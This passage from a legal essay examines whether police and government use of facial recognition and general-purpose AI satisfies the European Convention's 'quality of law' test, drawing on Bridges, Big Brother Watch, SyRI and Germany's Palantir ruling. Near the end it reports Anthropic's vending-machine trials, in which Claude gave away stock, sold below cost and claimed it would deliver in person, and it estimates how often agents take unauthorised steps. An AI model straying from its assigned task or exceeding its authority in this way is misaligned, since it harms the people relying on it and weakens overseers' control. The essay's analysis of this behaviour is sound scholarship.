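None of this requires legislation. The parties agreed on appeal that the force had the power to use the system. The judges held that a local policy can count as law if the force publishes it, citing *Munjaz v United Kingdom* (2012), in which the Strasbourg Court accepted a high-security hospital's own policy on isolating patients. They declined to decide whether the missing rules belonged in a national code or in each force's documents. The Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection and supported Bridges on this issue, cited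 an EU judgment that generally required a court or independent body to approve access to retained communications data in advance. The Court of Appeal distinguished it as a case about covert surveillance, EU law and proportionality.

The *Bridges* judgment supports the claim that many deployments would fail the quality of law test better than it supports the claim that they need dedicated legislation to pass. South Wales Police led nationally on the technology, worked with regulators and had lawyers, yet it still left the two most important questions to officers' discretion. But the court called for a better policy, and the Metropolitan Police later wrote one that passed.

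### Unlawful although proportionate

The court had already found the deployments unlawful, so it did not need to consider whether they were proportionate. It did so because it had heard full argument, and Bridges lost the point. His barrister, Dan Squires, argued that the judges should weigh the effect on everyone the cameras scanned. They answered that the effect on each of those people was as negligible as the effect on Bridges, and that the exercise was "not a question of simple multiplication". But they accepted that a challenge to a general measure, such as a policy or an Act, might call for weighing the effect on everybody.

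*Bridges*, a British facial recognition case, therefore shows that a tool can work and do little harm to each passer-by yet still be unlawful to use, as *Malone* showed for wiretaps. An authority defending a frontier AI system might not even be able to rely on the court's proportionality reasoning, because that depended on the near-instant deletion of Bridges's data.

The force lost on two other grounds. Its impact assessment was inadequate because it wrongly assumed that there was no breach of Article 8. The force had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires authorities to consider how their decisions may affect people of different races and sexes. It had never satisfied itself, directly or through an independent tester, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The lower court had thought a human check on each match was a sufficient safeguard, but the Court of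 Appeal pointed out that people also make mistakes in identifying strangers.

The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges found that understandable but held that the police force still had to fulfil its duty, which it could not delegate. Developers of frontier models are often just as secretive about training data, so an authority that buys such a model may have to arrange its own tests.

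### Strasbourg on facial recognition

The Strasbourg Court has since ruled on facial recognition in a judgment that people often cite for more than it decided. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester who was facing prison. The police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of a one-man demonstration. Glukhin said that the police had used facial recognition to identify and find him. The Russian government did not clearly deny this, and the Strasbourg Court accepted his account.

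In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the Court said it was essential to have detailed rules on the scope and application of facial recognition and strong safeguards against abuse, and that the need for safeguards was even greater when the technology is used live. Russian law allowed the authorities to process biometric data in connection with the administration of justice. The government did not point to any limits on when the police could use the technology, for what purposes or on whom, or to any procedures for authorisation, storage, supervision or complaints. The Court had "strong doubts" that this law met the quality of law requirement.

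But it did not find a violation on that ground. It went on to assume that the police were pursuing the legitimate aim of preventing crime, and held that using the technology against a peaceful protester accused of a minor offence was not necessary in a democratic society. That was the breach of Article 8. (The conviction separately breached Article 10.)

The passage on quality of law is therefore a strong hint, and what the Court found missing can serve as a checklist for any deployment that searches for people. The passage gives weaker support to the claim that only a statute would satisfy the test, because the Court asked for detailed rules without saying that a legislature must write them, and the government in that case offered no safeguards.

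### When Parliament's own rules fail

*Gillan and Quinton v United Kingdom* (2010) is the best authority for those who want a statute, but also an awkward one. In September 2003, police near an arms fair in London's Docklands stopped Kevin Gillan, a student, and Pennie Quinton, a journalist. Under section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000, a senior officer could authorise searches across an area if he considered it "expedient" for preventing terrorism. A minister had to confirm the authorisation within 48 hours, and it could last up to 28 days. Any officer in the area could then search anyone for articles connected with terrorism, without suspecting that the person had any. The Metropolitan Police had renewed its authorisation for the whole of London continuously since February 2001.

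The House of Lords, then the highest British court, upheld the power in 2006. Lord Bingham wrote that the public must not be vulnerable to officials who act on "personal whim, caprice, malice, predilection" or for a purpose other than the one for which they hold the power. He explained that this is what arbitrariness means in this context, and he thought the conditions in the Act were enough to prevent it.

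The Strasbourg Court disagreed and found that the searches were not in accordance with the law. "Expedient" meant little more than helpful, so nobody had to ask whether an authorisation was necessary. The time limit had no effect because the police kept renewing authorisations, and it appeared that no minister had ever refused or shortened one. An independent reviewer could criticise the use of the power but not stop it. Officers needed no grounds for choosing whom to search, so someone who suspected misuse would have almost no way to prove it. The Court also saw a risk that officers would use the power in a discriminatory way or against demonstrators.

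Section 44 failed the test even though it was primary legislation that Parliament had debated and ministers supervised. A power can be too vague even when an Act of Parliament grants it. Parliament later replaced section 44 with a narrower power, under which a senior officer must reasonably suspect that an act of terrorism will take place.

In *Thompson and Carlo*, Holgate and Farbey still relied on Lord Bingham's definition of arbitrariness. They could do so because the Strasbourg Court had rejected his conclusion without criticising the definition itself. The definition concerns an official's motives, though, while the Strasbourg Court was more worried about whether anybody could find out what those motives were.

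The difference matters more for AI than for cameras. A language model that picks 40 files out of 4,000 for closer attention has no malice or whims in the ordinary sense, and the caseworker who follows its suggestion may be conscientious. It is hard to see anything arbitrary here under Lord Bingham's definition. But the people in the 40 files may be no more able than Gillan was to show that somebody selected them for a bad reason, and on the Strasbourg reasoning that counts heavily against the rules.

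### What the critics asked for

The Home Office consultation that opened in December 2025 let critics say what legislation should contain. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) called the subject especially urgent because facial recognition had spread through police forces and private companies without any legislation specific to it. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, Silkie Carlo, the group's director, said that a government that took its own consultation seriously would halt police use until the consultation ended.

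Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) discussed whether the police should be able to search other public records with the technology, and who should decide when they can use it. The EU's AI Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes, and normally requires a court or independent authority to approve each use in advance. Neither the Court of Appeal in *Bridges* nor the High Court in *Thompson and Carlo* required independent approval.

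The proposal most directly relevant to frontier AI came from the law reform charity JUSTICE (2026), which wanted legislation to define its scope by what a tool does, whatever the technology. The legislation would cover any tool that the police or other law enforcers use to "identify, classify, match, monitor, infer information about, and/or profile" people. A language model that reads messages and reports who seems to be involved in a fraud would plainly fall within that definition. The legislation would also bind every public body that enforces the law, including local councils, the tax authority and the benefits department.

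Officials were more restrained but agreed on the need for change. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation's *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) found that the existing framework gave the police too little confidence to use the technology where appropriate, and did not assure the public that they were using it according to "sufficiently clear and accessible standards". This wording is close to that of the quality of law test, but the reviewer was commenting on public confidence, not accusing the police of acting unlawfully. In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, wanted a regulatory regime that turns principles such as necessity and responsibility into working rules. The commissioner can currently encourage forces to follow the surveillance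 camera code but cannot enforce it.

The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) welcomed the prospect of greater clarity but insisted that data protection law must stay central. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported that digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter in June, before the government had replied, on the minimum protections they expected.

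### What the planned legislation covers

The government's reply on 4 November 2026 drew on 1,261 completed online responses and 588 emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The new rules would be part of a Police Reform Bill and apply in England and Wales. They would cover the police and other public bodies that use these systems for law enforcement and some safeguarding work.

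The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for the bodies that may use "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies". It also promises to require rigorous independent testing for bias by age, sex or race, which responds to the failing in *Bridges*. The framework would require officers to believe that wanted people *could* be present, which is not hard to believe in a large city. The example in the *Bridges* judgment was stricter and referred to reasonable grounds to think that they *will* be present.

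The seriousness of the offence may matter more. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said she would not expect the police to use facial recognition over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. A statute could turn that expectation into a rule, but in 2019 the Divisional Court thought it neither necessary nor practical for legislation to specify which offences justify a place on a watchlist.

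The new watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing overseers. It would monitor compliance, advise on standards and make recommendations to ministers about emerging technologies. In an extreme case, if a force failed to comply, the watchdog could take enforcement action that might end in a court injunction against using the technology. The power to stop a force would therefore seem to rest with a judge, but the watchdog would still have more power than the reviewer in *Gillan and Quinton* had.

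General-purpose AI appears to be mostly outside the plan. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, the consultation asked whether to include "biometric, inferential, and object recognition tools". Inferential tools draw conclusions about people, for example about their emotions from video. A frontier model that analyses camera footage and describes what people are doing could well count as a "similar technology". A model that reads witness statements or summarises the contents of a phone uses no biometrics and does not monitor public places, so it is difficult to fit into a framework that the Home Office describes in terms of biometric and overt surveillance technologies. Whether the framework covers these uses will depend on the bill's definitions.

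The police already use AI for more than facial recognition. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), opened on 25 November, mentions AI that triages non-emergency calls, takes notes and transcribes. If the critics are right about the quality of law test, the Police Reform Bill could fix the problem for facial recognition but not for language models. A barrister might use the resulting Act against the police by asking why software that reads a person's private messages is subject to fewer rules than a camera.

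### Whether a statute can keep up

The British record partly supports the argument that technology develops faster than legislation. The surveillance camera code of 2013 mentioned facial recognition four years before the South Wales trial, but only in general terms. By 2020 it did not answer the important questions, and six years after *Bridges* there was still no bill.

Ministers caused part of that delay by maintaining for much of the time that existing law was enough. The proposals also try to deal with the problem of speed by dividing the rules between an Act and a code of practice, as Gikay's layered model would. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), dated 17 November, Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan and said Parliament must be able to add other technologies later. He expects facial recognition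 to spread into existing camera networks, body-worn video and drones.

Scotland already has a version of this arrangement. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Home Office consultation 2025 new legal framework for biometrics and forensics* describes a legal framework, in place since 2021, under which people who think the police are not following a code of practice can complain to the Commissioner, who has powers to investigate. The Commissioner, whose own office is part of the framework, reports that it works exceptionally well.

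The government would draft the code in consultation with the watchdog, which puts some distance between the rules and the officers who follow them. A force's own policy does not. But if the Act only says that use must be necessary and proportionate, and leaves watchlists, locations and offences to the code, ministers could still loosen most of the important safeguards. Webster asked which safeguards will be in primary legislation and which in the code, how necessity and proportionality will be measured, and whether the new body will have enough resources. For a general-purpose model, the Act would need to specify at least the kinds of task, the kinds of record and who may authorise a new use. The code could safely set version numbers and test thresholds.

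## The view that the test asks too little

An Act of Parliament could specify every kind of task and record and every authorising officer for a police AI system, and still give the police more power than they need. Some scholars and a few Strasbourg judges therefore think that the dispute over whether the rules belong in policy or statute misses the larger problem. A court that examines only whether the rules are clear can approve an oppressive system because officials have documented it well. A government that loses such a case can fix the fault by writing clearer rules, without intruding any less.

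British history partly supports this view. After *Malone*, Parliament passed legislation that let telephone tapping continue. After Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed in 2013 how much the American and British agencies were collecting, Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which added approval by a judge but kept bulk interception. But better drafting sometimes reduces intrusion, because officials may have to add a limit to a rule that is vague without one. The search power that followed *Gillan and Quinton*, for example, was narrower.

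### "Procedural fetishism"

The critics mostly have *Big Brother Watch* in mind, in which the majority accepted bulk interception in principle but found the British safeguards inadequate. In Verfassungsblog's *Procedural Fetishism and Mass Surveillance under the ECHR* (2021), the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute calls this approach "procedural fetishism". She argues that the judges checked the safeguards around the system but assumed that the system itself worked and was proportionate. In her view, the applicants' victory was a green light for governments. Mark Klamberg's *Big Brother's Little, More Dangerous Brother* (Verfassungsblog, 2021), about a Swedish case decided the same day, agrees with those who saw a "grand normalization of mass surveillance". Strasbourg Observers (2021), however, traces the Court's acceptance of bulk interception to German and British cases of the mid-2000s,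 when the practice was less controversial.

The most recent version of the critique, Duroy and Scheinin's *National Security as Exception* (2026), goes further. It argues that in mass surveillance cases the Court has effectively abandoned structured proportionality review, the same sequence of questions that the Met's authorising officers have to work through. Duroy and Scheinin think that national security, once a reason that governments had to substantiate, now works as an exception to Article 8, and that the case law gives states guidelines for making their surveillance look compliant. The Court's habit of considering the quality of the law and necessity together in secret surveillance cases helps explain this, because a state with the right safeguards can satisfy both at once.

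Duroy and Scheinin cite evidence that assessing necessity separately could have mattered. In 2015, experts for SURVEILLE, a European research project, scored surveillance technologies. They gave mass surveillance at best a medium score for usefulness and rated its intrusion into human rights as extremely high. Duroy and Scheinin consider these findings still highly relevant. But frontier models could weaken the part of the argument about usefulness, because software that can read and summarise intercepted messages might make bulk collection more useful as well as more intrusive. Greater usefulness would help a government show necessity, so this critique cannot rely for long on the claim that mass surveillance doesn't work.

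### What the separate opinions said

In the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), three of the 17 judges, Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak, agreed that the British system violated Article 8 but thought the Court had missed an opportunity. They objected that the majority told states to define certain matters clearly in law without saying what the definitions had to contain. For example, a state must set out the "grounds" for interception, but the majority did not say which grounds are acceptable. The three judges did not reject bulk interception as such.

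The three judges illustrated the difference with the British rules. The law allowed bulk interception in the interests of national security, a phrase they could not find defined anywhere, and they considered this a failure of foreseeability. It also allowed interception to prevent or detect serious crime, which it defined. An offence counted as serious if a first-time offender over 21 could expect at least three years in prison, or if it involved violence, substantial financial gain or a large number of people with a common purpose. The judges accepted that this definition was clear enough, but they had serious doubts about whether it was proportionate, because it covered so much.

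They also argued that weak substantive limits undermine procedural ones, because approving a request in advance protects nobody if the criteria for checking it are vague or missing. They wanted intelligence services to inspect a person's messages only after showing an objective observer that the person may be involved in activities that threaten a specific national security interest, or may be in contact with people who are. They also wanted a judge to approve any search that used an identified person's details.

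Judge Pinto de Albuquerque was the only member of the Court who thought that the Convention prohibits untargeted interception altogether. He would have allowed the authorities to search bulk traffic only for messages to and from a person they reasonably suspected of serious offences or of activities harmful to national security, and only with a judge's authorisation. By his count, twenty-three European states already prohibited untargeted bulk interception, explicitly or implicitly, and only seven operated it.

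In his opinion in the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, he accused the British government of arguing in a circle. The government said that a requirement of reasonable suspicion could not apply because the system was untargeted, but the system was untargeted because it did not require suspicion. He also objected that the majority gave states a wide margin in choosing a type of system and a narrower one in operating it. If the outer boundaries are wide, he wrote, "even the most stringent policing of them does little to safeguard against abuse". He concluded that the Court had "opened the gates" for an electronic Big Brother in Europe.

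Duroy and Scheinin look for a similar limit in *Podchasov v Russia* (2024), a case about Russian rules that required messaging services to store users' messages and help the security services decrypt them. They read the judgment as recognising a core of privacy that no national security argument can justify violating. Such a core would answer the procedural critique most directly, because a state could not avoid a prohibition by drafting its laws more carefully. But the Court also relied on the lack of sufficient safeguards, so a government with better rules could argue that it has not touched the core. Duroy and Scheinin themselves worry that *Podchasov* could remain an isolated "good" judgment against a "bad" country unless the Court applies it in a prominent Western European case.

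### From injured people to defective laws

The emphasis on procedure may result partly from letting more people complain. According to van der Sloot, when the Strasbourg Court concentrated on individual applicants, it normally rejected complaints about a law as such, about harm that had not yet happened, or on behalf of the public. Even when a state's law allowed prisons to monitor inmates' letters routinely, the Court would find that officials had violated the applicant's rights but would not tell the state to change the law.

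This approach worked badly for secret surveillance, since people usually cannot prove that anyone has read their messages. In *Roman Zakharov v Russia* (2015), the Court agreed to examine Russia's interception legislation in the abstract because the surveillance was secret, the legislation affected every user of mobile telephones, and people in Russia had no effective way to challenge it. Van der Sloot counts two more such cases by 2020 and concludes that the Court has gradually become a European constitutional court for privacy.

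People gained a way to challenge a whole system without proving that it had affected them, and the Court gained influence over legislatures, which it can now tell to amend their laws. But the Court's reasoning suffered. If a police force has kept one man's fingerprints, judges can weigh his interest against the public's. Van der Sloot explains that without a particular incident, the Court cannot assess whether officials struck a fair balance, and it accepts that the quality of the law itself is the only relevant test left. This led to a long list of minimum requirements for legislation, the kind of list that Zalnieriute criticises.

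The loss was probably avoidable, because courts can also weigh the effects of a general rule, as the UK Supreme Court did in *Gallagher*. But to do this for mass surveillance, judges need to know what the system achieves, and the government holds that information. Pinto de Albuquerque complained that the British government had not disclosed how many search terms it used or how precise they were, and that the Court had not insisted that it do so. He thought this left the majority with "educated guesses" about how much the system intruded.

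Governments have their own reasons for preferring a court that focuses on procedure. At conferences in Interlaken in 2010 and Brighton in 2012, the member states demanded that the Court leave more to national authorities, and Britain in particular accused it of second-guessing elected legislators. *Subsidiarity Post-Brighton* (2016) discusses one possible answer, in which the Court treats the quality of a state's decision-making as decisive when it assesses proportionality. A judge using this approach would examine how a parliament reached its decision as well as whether the resulting rule is clear. A ministry that bought an AI system without considering any alternative could therefore lose its case even if its rules were well drafted.

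### What a win on legality is worth

Defenders of the quality of law test reply to critics that it was never the whole inquiry. Holgate and Farbey quote Lord Hughes, who described legality in *Beghal v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2015) as a "prior test" that makes it possible for an interference to be proportionate but does not replace the question of whether it is. *Gallagher* shows how a legality requirement can help judges assess proportionality. The disclosure rules were so exact that the judges could see whom they covered and find parts of them disproportionate. If the rules had let officials disclose whatever seemed relevant, each person would probably have had to bring a separate case.

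The critics also underrate how often legality has been the harder test for governments. Bridges lost on proportionality but won on the quality of the law. In *Big Brother Watch*, all 17 judges found that the British interception system violated Article 8, although 16 of them accepted bulk interception in principle. If the Court had considered only whether such a system could be necessary, the government might well have won. In Privacy International's *UK mass interception laws violates human rights and fight continues*, one of the applicants called the quality of law finding "an important victory for human rights and the rule of law". The critics therefore need a stricter review of necessity in addition to the quality of law test, because weakening that test would only help governments win.

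The critics have a stronger case about what happens when nobody asks whether an interference is necessary and proportionate, as in *Thompson and Carlo*. The claimants may have had a tactical reason for leaving proportionality out, since the same barrister had lost that argument in *Bridges*. Inforrm cites the legal scholar Daragh Murray on the resulting lack of any ruling on necessity, and observes that the judgment has strengthened arguments for wider use of facial recognition. Tech Policy Press' *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* contrasts the case with *Bridges*, in which the Court of Appeal also examined matters such as racial bias.

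Holgate and Farbey stated that their court was not concerned with the merits of the technology. According to *Scotland Yard can keep using live facial recognition on people in London*, the Met responded that the courts had confirmed its approach as lawful and that "the question is no longer whether we should use Live Facial Recognition". It also urged the government and Parliament not to over-regulate. The Met was right about lawfulness as far as the case went, but the judgment did not settle whether the police should use the technology. The government later proposed legislation anyway, so the ruling did not end the political argument.

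The claimants' side has also blurred the line between clarity and proportionality. Local Government Lawyer reports a statement that facial recognition should be reserved for the most serious cases instead of scanning millions of people, and that the appeal will seek to achieve this. That is mainly an argument about proportionality. An appeal confined to the clarity of the policy could succeed without restricting facial recognition to those cases, because the Met could respond by writing a tighter definition of a crime hotspot and scanning as many people as before.

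### A documented deployment and a necessary one

Two imaginary uses of frontier AI show where the test helps and where it does not. In the first, a benefits department makes regulations under which a model reads every claimant's bank statements each month to look for undeclared income. The department publishes the regulations, the model version, the deletion dates and the appeals procedure. A person reviews each case the model flags, and an independent inspector audits the results. But the department's trial found that comparing claims with employers' payroll records, which it already holds, would catch nearly all the same people. Bank statements also show where claimants shop, which doctors they pay and which causes they donate to.

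In the second example, detectives looking for a kidnapped child seize a phone with 200,000 messages in four languages. No team could read the messages in time, so one detective uses a general-purpose model to search them for likely locations. The police force has no policy on such tools, and nobody keeps a record of what the detective asked the model.

| | Benefits department | Detectives |
|---|---|---|
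| Quality of law | Probably passes | Probably fails, unless the general power to examine seized phones is precise enough |
| Necessity | Should fail, because a less intrusive method works nearly as well | Probably passes |
| Remedy for the fault | Stop reading the statements | Write and publish rules |

If the people affected challenge only the quality of the law, the department wins even though it reads the private records of millions without good reason, and the detectives lose even though they may have saved a child. Critics of the test object to this kind of result. There are still good reasons to find against the detectives. The next officer might use the same tool on the phone of a suspected shoplifter, or to look for messages about a former partner, and without rules or records nobody could distinguish these uses from the first search. One detective's judgment made that search justifiable,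 and the law gave no assurance that the next officer would share it.

The department's paperwork makes its fault provable. A claimant who knows which records the model reads, and for what purpose, can argue that payroll data would be enough. But the claimant also needs to know about the trial, which the regulations don't require the department to publish. A government can meet high standards of clarity about what a system does while disclosing little about whether it needs the system.

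General-purpose models widen this gap in two ways. They can draft policies, impact assessments and training manuals in minutes, so extensive paperwork is now weaker evidence that anyone thought carefully about the deployment. And a model built for many tasks is rarely the least intrusive tool for any one of them. A department could often use simpler software, or give the same model fewer records, such as a list of monthly deposits instead of full bank statements. Whether it should have done so is a question of necessity, which a court will consider only if a claimant raises it.

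## Whether the use of a general-purpose system can be foreseen

Foreseeability comes up in nearly every dispute about the quality of the law. Interference involving a general-purpose model can seem unforeseeable, because even the model's developer cannot predict exactly how it will answer a given question.

That argument is confused, because people must be able to foresee when officials may use a power, but the test does not directly require anyone to predict what a tool will then produce. A police force can have clear rules about when handlers may take a sniffer dog through a railway station, even though nobody knows which suitcase the dog will stop at. The Met's facial recognition policy passed the test in 2026, although nobody could say in advance which passers-by the software would wrongly match.

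Oswald, McCartney and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*. They think it is unrealistic to expect the public to foresee how the technology operates, but reasonable to expect people to understand which activities the law regulates and with what safeguards.

A model's unpredictability therefore mainly raises a question of accuracy, which courts can weigh under proportionality or equality law. It raises a question of foreseeability when the model's output determines something the rules were supposed to determine, such as whom officials look at or which records they open.

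### When the model sets the criteria

The EU's Passenger Name Record Directive requires airlines to send booking data to a special unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the data with databases or with "pre-determined criteria" to find previously unsuspected passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff then check each match by hand. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case from Belgium, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly.

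In one of its narrow readings, the CJEU held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning AI systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. It added that such technology is opaque, so staff might be unable to find out why a program had flagged a passenger. The manual check would then be pointless, and the passenger might have no effective way to challenge the result in court.

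The judges were much more tolerant of wrong results. They accepted that the software makes a fairly large number of errors and relied on staff to catch them. The authorities need not tell passengers the criteria while handling their case, as long as passengers can understand how the system works well enough to decide whether to sue. The criteria can also change, and the units must review them regularly, partly to reduce false matches, but people have to make the changes.

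The ruling rests on the directive and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so it doesn't bind a court applying the Convention. Its reasoning is easier to apply under the Convention than its holding, which depends on the directive's wording. If software can change the grounds on which the state singles people out, nobody can rely on the written grounds.

It is less clear that the ruling would exclude a language model. *Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Law* (Huck, 2026) explains that a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed once training ends, so it learns nothing new while officials use it. A ministry could argue that its model therefore cannot change its own criteria. But nobody at the ministry set those criteria. According to Huck, the model learns no explicit if-then rules and produces whatever continuation is statistically plausible. The CJEU's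 objection about opacity seems to apply to such a model as much as to one that keeps learning.

Whether the use of a general-purpose model can be foreseen depends largely on what staff ask it to do. A passenger information unit could use a language model to identify who paid for a ticket from a badly formatted booking, and then apply its own written criterion about payments. If it asked the model which passengers looked suspicious, the model would supply the criterion.

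The French Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes against the French constitution, had taken a similar position four years earlier. A data protection statute of 2018 allowed public authorities to take some individual decisions by algorithm alone, and senators objected that officials would hand over their judgment to programs that revise their own rules. On 12 June 2018 the Council upheld the provision because it only let authorities apply rules and criteria they had defined in advance. An authority must be able to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how the program handled the case. It therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. Read literally, this requirement allows an authority to use such an algorithm if its officials approve each revision, even if they do so without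 testing it.

### The Dutch SyRI judgment

Of the four decisions closest to the problem, only the Dutch one, on SyRI, applied the Convention. SyRI ("system risk indication") linked records from tax, benefits and other agencies to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Dedicated legislation listed the categories of data the agencies could combine. When the software flagged someone, the ministry could issue a risk report marking that person as worth investigating.

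The state refused to disclose SyRI's risk model or its indicators. It denied that SyRI used self-learning methods, but the District Court of The Hague could not verify this and found that the legislation left room for them. The court considered the system too opaque for anyone to check. On 5 February 2020 it ruled that the legislation violated Article 8 because it did not strike a fair balance and so was not necessary in a democratic society.

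The court expressly left open whether the legislation was accessible and foreseeable enough. SyRI is therefore an authority on necessity, and citing it as a quality of law judgment is a stretch. But the court relied largely on missing safeguards, which the Strasbourg Court often examines under the quality of law. The case also shows that a government can have a dedicated statute listing the permitted data and still lose because the public cannot find out what the software does with that data.

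### Judging a power by its widest use

The police system most like a general-purpose one came before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in *Automated data analysis* (2023). In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, a program from the American company Palantir that links previously separate police databases and searches across them. Hesse renamed the program hessenDATA and, in 2018, gave it its own legal basis. Hamburg passed a very similar provision in 2019 but had not used it. About 2,100 people had access to hessenDATA and used it in around 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them to prevent crime before any specific danger had arisen. The platform automatically took in files on people who had only witnessed a crime, reported one or been in a traffic accident.

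On 16 February 2023 the court found the crime prevention powers in both laws unconstitutional. It declared Hamburg's void and let Hesse keep using its own, under strict conditions, until 30 September at the latest. The powers to analyse data in response to a specific danger remained in force because the complaints about them were inadmissible. The court held that the crime prevention powers violated the right to informational self-determination, which it derives from the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. It found them disproportionate because they allowed very serious intrusions without a strict enough condition for their use.

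To decide how serious the intrusions were, the judges looked at what the laws permitted. Hamburg had changed the words "data analysis" to "data interpretation", mainly to signal that it did not want self-learning algorithms, but the judges found that the new word excluded nothing. It made no difference that the police did not use the powers to the full. The limits of the technology of the day made no difference either, because the court assesses a law as if everything it permits were already possible.

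The German approach is close to Lord Kerr's focus on the reach of a power, which the Court of Appeal did not adopt in *Bridges*. Under the German approach, a police force that allowed its officers to "use AI to support investigations" would have to defend everything those words cover, including what future models can do.

The court also graded searches by how open-ended they are. Checking a known name against a database is the mildest kind. The intrusion grows when the software searches for statistical irregularities that no officer had a reason to look for, traces them through other databases and produces new suspicions. It is particularly serious when the software rates how dangerous a person is. The police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards. If a legislature wants to allow analysis before any danger is identifiable, it must limit the data and methods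 in the statute itself and explicitly exclude self-learning systems.

The judges let officials fill in technical details, as long as the officials document and publish those details. Because people rarely learn that the police have analysed their data, few sue, and the courts get little chance to clarify a vague law. The Strasbourg Court reasoned in a similar way about secret wiretaps in *Malone*.

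Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of new federal and state laws since the ruling. He notes that the court, as in almost three dozen earlier decisions on the information powers of security agencies, asked for better rules and did not reject the instrument. Critics of the Strasbourg Court complain of the same pattern. In December 2024 Hesse lifted its restrictions on AI in the platform. GFF, the civil rights organisation behind the 2023 case, has complaints pending against the laws of Hesse and Bavaria. A later judgment, of 1 October 2024, concerned the Federal Criminal Police Office's use and storage of data, so the court has yet to rule on a law that openly permits AI. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, likewise considers the constitutional limits largely unsettled.

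### When the model chooses its own steps

Facial recognition software performs one operation, but an agent given a goal decides what to search, what to read and when to stop. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that this breaks the EU AI Act's assumption that a system has clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risks afterwards. The same problem arises for any rule that describes a tool by its intended use.

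They illustrate the problem with 2025 trials in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a vending machine in its office. Claude was told to stock things that employees wanted, set prices and make a profit. It sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. It also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and tried to contact the company's security team when someone told it that it was a computer program. Months later Anthropic repeated the trial with better models and a second agent as "CEO", and the results in its own office improved substantially. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

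Models have improved a great deal since the trials, so the results are poor evidence of how often a current model would stray from its task. The contrast between the two offices is more useful, because the system behaved differently with different people. A police force could not safely infer from a supplier's demonstration, or from another force's pilot, how an agent would behave with its own officers and files.

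The risk that an agent takes an unauthorised step also grows with the number of steps in the task. Suppose that an agent takes 50 steps to finish a task, and that each step has an independent 1% chance of going beyond what the detective asked for. The chance that the whole task stays within bounds is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60%. If a force used the agent in 14,000 cases a year, as often as Hesse used its platform, roughly 5,500 would include at least one unauthorised step. Even if the chance per step were only one in 10,000, there would be about 70 such cases a year.

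An occasional step outside a system's authority is an error, like a false match, and does not make a power unforeseeable. The rules are at fault if they don't make clear which steps fall outside that authority. According to Huck, the German federal government has been running autonomous administrative agents in 17 municipalities since March 2026 without a coherent plan to reform administrative law for AI. The agents may work well, but in a disputed case it would be hard to say whether one had exceeded its authority.

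### A police agent with three sources

Suppose a police force gives an agent access to its crime records, its custody images and the open web, under a policy that allows detectives to use it "to support investigations". A detective working on a series of burglaries asks the agent who is likely to be responsible. The agent reads the reports, finds that the burglar always came in through patio doors, and searches the crime records for the same method, which produces 60 names. It removes the people who were in prison at the time, compares the custody images of the rest with photographs on social media to see who has been in the area, and reads the page of one man's sister. It then reports five names in order of likelihood. The detective did not choose any of these steps, although each is defensible.

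The example is realistic. According to a Bundestag paper, the German federal government proposed bills on 29 April 2026 that would allow the police to search the internet for biometric matches, analyse data automatically and train AI models on personal data. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, objects that nothing in the bills prevents officers from searching far more data than they need.

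The "who" and "where" questions from *Bridges* apply to the agent too, along with several that facial recognition never raised.

| Question | What a policy can fix in advance | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Why may officers use it? | The offences, and a written reason for each task | Little, if someone checks the reasons |
| Who may it look for? | Whose records can start a search, and how far it may follow their contacts | Which other people it comes across |
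| Where may it look? | A list of websites, or no web access | What is on those websites |
| Which data may it use? | Named databases, and exclusions such as medical records | Sensitive details in free-text reports |
| Which tools may it use? | Permissions, such as searching records without editing them | How it combines the tools |
| What may it infer? | A ban on ranking suspects or guessing someone's religion | Which clues influenced the answer |
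| Which model version? | A named version, and tests before any change | How a new version handles cases unlike the tests |

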